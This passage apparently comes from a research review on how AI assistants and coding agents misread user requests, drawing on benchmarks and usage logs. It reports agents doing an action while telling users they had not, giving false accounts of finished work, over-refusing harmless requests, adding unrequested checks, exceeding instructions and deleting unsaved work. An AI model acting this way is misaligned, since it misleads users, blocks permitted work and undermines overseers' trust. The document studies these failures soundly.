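In the smallest and most worrying group, 115 runs, the agent carried out the action and told the user that it had not. If the travel assistant did this, it would cancel the ticket and write, "I haven't changed your booking, because I can't transfer it to your sister." The error rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made this error in 10.1 and 8.6 per cent of the runs in which they should not have made a change.

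Some agents discovered a problem only after they had acted. Liu and colleagues describe a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would check for a seat before cancelling, but some agents cancelled first, found no suitable flight, and told the user that the rebooking had failed. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They understood that the user wanted a new flight, so better reading would not have been enough. They needed to do the steps in a safer order or follow a fixed rule to confirm every cancellation.

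In another case, three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. The scoring program checked which actions an agent had attempted. If it had checked only the final account balance, these runs would have appeared safe.

### Finding out what a vague request means

When an assistant asks a question, the question has to be useful. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, studied whether models can discover which task a user has in mind, without requiring the models to carry it out. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who can't see the whole situation. Here the user's intended task is hidden, and the assistant can learn about it only through conversation.

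They began with fully described tasks in three settings: choosing a product on Amazon, producing professional work such as a report, and carrying out computer tasks from a command line. Each task then went through these steps:

1. A language model rewrote the task as a vague request. A user who wants a toy excavator for a small child might say only "I need something to keep him busy".
2. Another language model played the user. It knew the true task and revealed more about it in reply to the assistant's messages.
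3. The assistant could talk to this simulated user for up to 15 turns and chose when to stop and start the task.
4. After every turn, in a separate conversation, the assistant ranked 15 possible tasks. One was the true task and the other 14 were similar to it.

The main measure was how often the assistant ranked the true task first when it decided to start. Ranking the tasks at random would put the true one first 1 time in 15, or 6.7 per cent. The table gives results for the vaguest requests.

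| Setting | Average of 14 models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22% | 54% | 8% |
| Professional work | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Command line | 32% | 61% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano came last in all three settings, scoring at about the level of chance. The average model did much better than chance but still ranked the wrong task first more than two-thirds of the time. The models made these errors even though they could do the work. All 14 scored between 81 and 88 per cent on fully specified shopping tasks.

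Some models barely used the conversation. The GPT-5.4 models usually committed themselves within about two turns, in every setting. Dai and colleagues measured what these models learned by their entropy, a number that is high when belief is spread over many tasks and low when it is concentrated on a few. On a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated the fall in entropy *H* between the start and the turn *T* at which the assistant committed itself:

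$$\text{information gained} = H_0 - H_T$$

For the GPT-5.4 models, this was about 0 in shopping and no more than 0.03 in the other two settings. For Qwen3.5 models it reached 0.29 after six to eight turns. But asking for longer didn't guarantee success. The smallest Qwen3.5 model took many turns and still identified only 16 per cent of the shopping tasks. A belief can also become more concentrated on the wrong task.

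### Whether people ask better questions

To compare models with people, Dai and colleagues had 50 people take the assistant's place. This test covered only shopping and used more concrete requests, such as one for something exciting for a little kid who loves big construction vehicles. Each person talked to the simulated user about one of five products. The participants identified the right product 48 per cent of the time. On the same products, the best model was right 37 per cent of the time and the median model about 25 per cent. These figures can't be compared with the averages for the vaguest requests.

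People scored well above the median model, but their 11-point lead over the best model could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors are 7 points for people and 6 for that model. The results also varied by product. People identified an antacid more often than any model did, but they identified dog treats only two-thirds of the time, while seven of the 14 models identified them every time.

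A further test helps explain why people did well. Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the human conversations and asked them to identify the product. The median model's accuracy rose from about 25 to 49.5 per cent, and eight of the 14 models did better than the people who had held the conversations. The models could work out what a user wanted from good questions and answers, but had trouble producing such questions themselves. The travel assistant might likewise understand "My sister should have it" and still ask the user to choose between a new date and a different seat.

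### Training an assistant to be less confidently wrong

Dai and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3.5 model on shopping conversations. One version learned from examples (supervised fine-tuning), and another learned by trial and error from a score (reinforcement learning). The score rose as the right product moved up the ranking, but it fell slightly with every turn, so it rewarded the model for finding that product quickly.

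They then divided the results by whether the model was right and whether it was confident, counting it as confident when its belief was more concentrated than usual.

| Outcome | Before training | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 11.0% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Unsure and right | 4.0% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Confident and wrong | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
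| Unsure and wrong | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of right answers only from 15 to 24 per cent, but it cut confident misreadings by almost two-thirds. The model mostly learned to be unsure when it was wrong, which is valuable if the assistant asks or declines when unsure. Before training, an assistant that acted only when confident would have acted on 64 per cent of requests and been wrong on 83 per cent of those. After reinforcement learning, it would have acted on 36 per cent and been wrong on 53 per cent of those. Its confidence had become much more informative but was still far from a safe basis for action.

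This is encouraging evidence that training can reduce confident misreading, but it comes from one small model in one setting. The model also counted as "confident" whenever its belief was more concentrated than the experiment's median, rather than when it passed a threshold a developer would choose.

The study's design also limits what it can show about unfamiliar requests. The true task was always among the 15 candidates, so requests were only underspecified, and a good enough conversation could always identify the task. Researchers could test unfamiliar requests by removing the true task from some lists and adding a "none of these" option. The results might be quite different, because a model trained to find the best of 15 candidates could learn that one of them is always right.

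Two other choices may have affected the scores. Dai and colleagues switched the models' extended reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so they might do better in ordinary use. The simulated user was also cooperative, although results were similar when real people replaced it. With three of the assistant models, the right product came first in 41 per cent of conversations with people and 42 per cent with the simulator. But these people already had a definite product in mind, so the comparison doesn't cover users who aren't sure what they want.

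### Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones

An assistant can also misread a request as one it must refuse. Developers train language models to recognise harmful requests, so "help with a scam" is in effect one of the assistant's known goals. If a marketing student asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, the assistant may mistake her question for the nearest forbidden request and refuse. The travel assistant makes the same kind of error when it cancels the ticket, because it also replaces the user's goal with a familiar one.

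Liu and colleagues cite XSTest and OR-Bench, two earlier collections of test questions, as evidence that safety training makes models refuse too much. Most earlier studies counted needless refusals of single messages, so they couldn't show whether a model would change its response after the user explained herself.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested this with 398 requests that look harmful, each paired with a harmless purpose. For each request, they listed an average of 18 items of harmless information that would help the user, and measured how much of it each of 14 models provided. They compared the model's first reply, its reply when the user stated her purpose at the outset, and everything it provided over a longer conversation in which she explained herself. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the share of cases in which a model provided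 something harmful, in its first reply and then at any point in the longer conversation.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the outset | Longer conversation with explanation | Harmful content, first reply → longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 25% | 53% | 6% → 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 8% → 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 68% | 66% | 25% → 66% |
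| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 9% → 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 4% → 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 72% | 75% | 8% → 27% |

All six models gave about twice as much useful information when the user stated her purpose at the start. They could provide the information but left it out because of how they interpreted the request. They could also interpret the request as harmless, so their over-refusal seems to come from a strong bias toward a familiar interpretation rather than an inability to recognize the user's goal.

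Zheng and colleagues found that 13 of the 14 models covered more of the 18 items in the longer conversation than when they knew the purpose from the start. They suggest that context built up over a conversation works better than stating everything in one message. Some of the difference may come from length, since a model that writes several replies has more chances to cover the items. But length alone can't explain most of the improvement. Models gained 24 to 51 percentage points over their first reply in conversations that included an explanation, compared with 5 to 20 points in conversations of similar length without one.

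### What users can do about a refusal

The user's reply to a refusal made a large difference. A model provided about 16 points more of the checklist than its own average when the user explained her purpose, and 15 points more when she repeated her request with the purpose included. It provided 7 points less when she objected to the refusal or only reworded her request. An objection such as "Why won't you help me with this?" contains no new information about her purpose, so it is reasonable for a model not to change its mind. But many people respond to an unfair refusal this way, and they can't learn from a bare refusal that an explanation would work better.

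An assistant could solve this by asking "What do you need this for?" instead of waiting for the user to guess. Answering would take an honest user a few seconds. But a dishonest user can also claim to be taking a marketing course. The test doesn't cover this problem, because every simulated user had a harmless purpose.

Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more helpful after an explanation, with only a small increase in harmful content (last column of the table). Qwen3-Next-80B became even more helpful, but it produced harmful content in 65 per cent of the conversations. Even though the stated purpose was harmless, it also provided harmful information that the honest user didn't need. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a conversation counts as harmful if any one reply is harmful, and longer conversations contain more replies. This doesn't explain the large difference between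 the two models, because their conversations followed the same plan.

A refusal also doesn't prove that the assistant misread the request. Suppose that helping a scammer does 20 times as much harm as refusing an honest user, and that the assistant has to choose between the two without asking. If *p* is the probability that the sender is a scammer, it should refuse when

$$20p > 1 - p$$

which is true when *p* is above about 5 per cent. The assistant could therefore be 90 per cent sure that the student is honest, and right about her, and still have good reason to refuse. A count of refusals would put this in the same category as a real misreading. The two differ in what would help: a better understanding of the request would correct the misreading, whereas the cautious refusal calls for more evidence about the user, or for an answer that gives the student what she needs and leaves out what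 only a scammer would want.

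## Records of assistants in real use

Logs of real use contain only what the user and the assistant wrote to each other. Unlike researchers who wrote the request for an experiment, analysts of these logs have to infer what the user wanted, usually from the user's complaints. The largest studies are of coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run the code in a developer's project.

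### Finding misunderstandings in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects, which developers had made public between September 2024 and April 2026. In about 60 per cent of the sessions, the agent worked inside a code editor. In the rest it ran from the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks. The researchers looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and counted them only if the developer then objected or corrected the agent in the chat. They worked in three steps:

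1. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every episode it found, with quotations as evidence.
2. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each record. It kept 16,118 of 29,896.
3. It then labelled each remaining episode by what went wrong, why, what damage followed and who put it right.

Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 per cent of them genuine. The model's labels were less reliable. In a sample of 100 episodes, they matched the experts' final labels 84 per cent of the time for what went wrong and 72 per cent for the cause. The experts had often disagreed with each other about causes.

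| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It gave a false account of its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.56% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| It ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% |

The shares are of episodes, not requests, and they add up to more than 100 per cent because an episode can have several labels. The researchers found about 13 episodes per 100 developer messages in editors and 5 per 100 on the command line. That works out at roughly 4 misread intentions per 100 messages in editors and 1 per 100 on the command line.

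### Plausible readings of incomplete requests

Tang and colleagues describe the typical misreading as a plausible interpretation of a request that left something open rather than a complete misunderstanding. In one session, a developer asked whether they could "paginate" a page of popular memes. The agent made the page load more memes as the visitor scrolled, and called this pagination. The developer, who had apparently expected page buttons, asked how to get to the next page. Both designs are common ways to divide a long list, and the agent could have found out which one the developer wanted by asking one question.

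The researchers' labels only partly support this description. Under those labels, an underspecified instruction caused 44.10 per cent of the misread intentions, and the rest had another cause or none visible in the log. The cause labels are often wrong, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

Some of the misread requests were complete. A developer making a presentation asked why slide 2 was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a request for a repair, changed the format and reported that it had fixed the problem. The developer had asked only for an explanation and wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Agents that did more than developers asked repeatedly treated questions as permission to change something. The slide error resembles the travel assistant's, since repairs are familiar work for a coding agent, but this agent announced the change, so the developer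 could object in the next message.

In both examples, the agent could have done what the developer wanted, whether adding page buttons or explaining the landscape slide, but it mistakenly chose another goal it knew. The logs contain little evidence about unfamiliar requests because an agent that can write code can do most of what developers ask.

### Habits and false reports

The study also labels cases where agents followed their usual practice instead of an explicit instruction. Some agents added safety checks to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal. Others refused to use an available language model because their knowledge was out of date. Others declined to take a screenshot although they had a tool for it, a false rejection caused by a mistaken idea of what they could do.

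The labelling model gave this label to 2.44 per cent of episodes, but was supposed to do so only when the conversation showed a default at work. It put another 36.49 per cent under a residual label for agents that ignored a clear instruction for no visible reason, and marked the cause of 26.85 per cent as impossible to determine. Trained habits could be responsible for many of the episodes in these two groups or for almost none, so the low figure doesn't show that habits rarely cause errors.

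Agents gave false accounts of their own work far more often. One developer asked an agent to check that a feature was finished and working. The agent reported that all 10 parts were complete, but in the next message the developer pasted in an error about a missing database column. The agent had overstated its progress on the right task rather than substituting a different one.

The study has no separate label for silent substitution, so its figures don't show how common it was. The closest match is a group of about 1,000 episodes, or 6 per cent of the total, in which the agent both violated an explicit instruction and gave a false account of its work. It might report, for example, that it had met a condition when it had not. Some of these agents may have tried to follow the instruction and failed.

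Estimates of false reporting also vary with the definition. The figure of 22.58 per cent amounts to about 18 false reports per 100 sessions. The research organisation Transluce found agents "overselling" their success in 1.8 per cent of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection that overlaps with this one. Transluce presumably required more than a claim that turned out to be wrong.

### Who corrects the agent

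In about 91 per cent of episodes, the log doesn't show whether anyone solved the problem. In 91.49 per cent of the other 1,504, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in only 2.99 per cent.

These figures may understate how often agents catch their own mistakes. An episode counted only if the developer objected, so errors that an agent fixed before the developer saw them would usually not appear. Once a problem had reached developers, though, they did most of the correcting. Their attention may explain why 90.50 per cent of episodes led only to wasted effort and lost trust. In eleven episodes, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

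The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, and better models are a likely reason. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 109 tasks, rebuilt from real sessions, and had a language model play the user. The strongest model needed the equivalent of 1.38 corrections per task and the weakest 2.17, though the simulated user might notice different mistakes from a real one.

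Part of the fall may instead be due to command-line sessions, which have less than half as many episodes per message and made up more of the data in later months. Tang and colleagues checked the two settings separately for changes in the mix of errors, but not in the overall rate. Violations of explicit instructions grew as a share of episodes in both settings, while misread intentions showed no significant trend in either. False reports grew significantly only when the researchers combined the settings, so that increase may also be due to the growing share of command-line sessions.

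### Two more records of coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a growing collection of sessions from developers who agreed to publish them. An early release of it supplied 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions in the larger study, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *SWE-Together* took 48 of its tasks from *SWE-chat*.

By September 2026, SWE-chat had grown to almost 18,000 sessions. A language model rated each from 0 to 100 for how well the agent had fulfilled the developer's requests, and 87.5 per cent scored at least 50. Human raters scored a smaller sample, and a similar share got at least 50. The researchers then read the 50 sessions with the lowest scores. The two common failures were interruptions that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful and work that had no connection to the request. These were extreme cases,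 and the researchers don't say whether the agents had misunderstood the requests or lost track of them.

In SWE-chat, developers using Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, interrupted it or pushed back in 50.2 per cent of turns. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent. The rate of interruption and pushback is ten times the rate of episodes that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, where most sessions also used Claude Code. However, pushback in SWE-chat includes any correction or bug report, even when the developer supplies information the agent could not have known. The rate therefore measures how much steering agents receive, and only a fraction of that steering concerns misread goals.

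In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to count errors whether or not anyone complained. They defined kinds of misbehaviour by reading hundreds of sessions that Meta's developers had marked with a "dislike", then ran classifiers on a random sample of nearly 43,000 sessions, most of which presumably had no such mark. One kind is "specification drift", in which the agent diverges from the task the user specified. The classifiers detected failures to follow instructions in 15.95 per cent of sessions and unrequested changes in 6.62 per cent.

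Their main example is close to silent substitution. A developer asked the agent to review some code with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent started reading the code itself. It used the tool after a monitoring program reminded it of the instruction. The agent had the right tool and could follow the request, so its first choice looks like a preference that a reminder could overcome. But specification drift is a broad category that also includes overlong explanations and ignored feedback.

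When the monitor intervened once for specification drift, the agent recovered in 88 per cent of cases, as judged by another language model. Some of these agents would have recovered anyway. The monitor found misbehaviour of any kind in 15.1 per cent of its checks in sessions with reminders, compared with 18.6 per cent in randomly chosen sessions without them. The reminders helped, but much less than the recovery rate suggests.

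### How often chat assistants ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared chat assistants with people. It used conversations with OpenAI's models from two services, WildChat and Bing Chat, and conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each message by what the writer was doing, such as clarifying something or correcting a misunderstanding.

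| | Chat assistants (WildChat, Bing Chat) | Human assistants (MultiWOZ) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper's headline result is that language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, based on 2 per cent of the assistants' turns and 6 per cent of users' turns in the same chats. People who played assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns, yet their users corrected them far less often. They may have been better at choosing when to ask, or their tasks may have been easier. The researchers warn that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult.

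Chat assistants often made up for not asking what the user meant by giving long answers that went beyond the question. Such an answer can cover several readings of a request, but this doesn't work when the assistant has to act rather than answer.

The WildChat data only loosely fit the idea that misreadings come mostly from missing information, in which case one correction should usually settle them. Users signalled a problem in 12 per cent of their messages, but in 30 per cent of those sent right after a message that had signalled one. In the other 70 per cent of cases, either the assistant had now understood or the user had given up. Users with several conversations began 10.7 per cent of their sessions by correcting or rephrasing an instruction from the previous half hour.

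### Acting on a voice assistant's answer

*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) shows why an unnoticed error matters when people act on the answer. In a laboratory, 54 people asked Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems in their own words. One problem was what to take for a headache if you have asthma and a nut allergy and are on blood thinners. The participants then said what they would do, but did not do it.

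In a study of voice assistants, participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. A doctor and a pharmacist judged that 49 of those actions could have caused harm, and that 27 of the 49 could have caused death. These figures don't estimate how often voice assistants hurt people, because the researchers wrote most of the problems so that a wrong action could be dangerous and asked the judges to consider the worst case.

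The researchers analysed 44 harmful cases, in which misreading was only one possible cause. In 6 cases, the person asked a complete and correct question and the assistant gave incorrect information. In another 7, the person acted on an incomplete answer. The assistant may have misunderstood some of these questions, or it may have understood them and used a poor source. In other cases, the person ignored a warning or acted on only part of a long answer.

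In 4 cases, the assistant failed to deal with the full question, so users left out some of the details and tried again. The assistant answered the simpler question, and the users acted on answers that didn't account for the missing details, such as blood thinners. The users themselves had reduced unfamiliar requests to ones the assistant could handle, so the misreading isn't visible in the last question and answer alone.

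Misreading is also easy to confuse with mishearing. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) cites an earlier study of Google Home that separated the two. The device misheard the user 13 per cent of the time. In another 24 per cent of cases, it recognised the words but gave an answer that didn't help with the task, which is closer to a misread goal. Most often, in 40 per cent of cases, it said it couldn't help.

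Their own experiment tested whether people are warier when they hear that an assistant has misunderstood them. A simulated assistant repeated each of 32 participants' questions, correctly or in garbled form, and then gave harmful advice. People who heard a correct version were more likely to say they would follow the advice. The evidence is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.04 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. If the effect is real, repeating a request back helps users catch a misreading, but it can also make them trust a bad answer to a question the assistant understood.

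### Errors that leave no complaint

If the travel assistant mistakenly cancels a ticket and replies "All done!", the user may write "Thanks!" and leave, so the log looks like a success. She may discover the mistake at the airport and complain to the airline's staff, but her complaint won't appear in the log.

A log of complaints therefore includes only the misreadings that users both notice and mention to the assistant. Suppose an assistant misreads 100 of 1,000 requests, and users notice 50 of these misreadings but mention only 30 in the chat. The log would suggest an error rate of 3 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. None of these studies measured what share of misreadings users noticed, or what share of those they mentioned.

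Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their study misses cases in which a developer silently rejected or repaired the agent's work. Their second pass discarded about 2,700 records of alleged misreadings of the developer's intention because they contained no objection from the developer, and the study kept about 4,300 episodes of misread intent. Some of the discarded records may describe real misreadings that the developer missed or tolerated, while others reflected only the language model's judgment. The researchers had also instructed the model not to infer hidden misreadings, so its records may leave out many more.

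The amount of agent-written code that developers keep is another clue. Baumann and colleagues compared what agents wrote with what developers finally saved, and found that developers had deleted about 30 per cent of the agents' lines. Developers can delete a line without telling the agent or explaining why, so it is unknown how many of these lines were good answers to the wrong request.

SWE-chat may be missing some of the worst sessions, because a session never enters the collection if the developer abandons everything the agent has done. The sessions it does include scored an average of 73.2 out of 100. The researchers calculate that if 10 per cent of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9. At 30 per cent, it would be 51.2.

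People can also stop making requests that have failed. The 2018 voice-assistant study cites research on a calendar assistant whose users sometimes settled for a poor result or quit. Suppose 30 of an airline's 1,000 users want to transfer a ticket one month, and the assistant misreads all of them. If 20 of the 30 phone the airline next time, the log will contain only 10 such requests among 980. The error rate will have fallen from 3 to 1 per cent although the assistant hasn't changed. The airline might even conclude that too few people want to transfer tickets for the goal to be worth adding.

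Trends over time have the same weakness. If agents misread 100 requests one year and developers notice 80, and the next year agents misread 90 and developers notice 50, complaints fall by more than a third while errors fall by only a tenth. This could happen if developers check less of the work as agents do more of it. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the saved code more than doubled in eight months. Developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, which is mildly reassuring, but they could only push back against problems they had noticed.

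Complaints can also exaggerate the number of misreadings, because a developer may change her mind and then "correct" an agent that had understood her the first time. A raw count of pushback includes such cases, while the stricter study tried to exclude them. The figure of 50 per cent of turns with some pushback or interruption is therefore probably far too high an estimate of misreading. The figure of 1 to 4 misread intentions per 100 messages is more likely to be too low, though nobody knows by how much.

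Checking a random sample of sessions, as Meta's engineers did, can find errors that no user complained about. But their classifiers relied only on the log. If a user's words fit two goals and she accepted the wrong result without noticing, the log would not show the error, and somebody would have to ask her what she had wanted. For example, an airline could ring 200 passengers whose tickets its assistant had cancelled and ask whether they had wanted that. If 6 said no, the estimated error rate for cancellations would be 3 per cent, with a margin from about 1 to 6 per cent.
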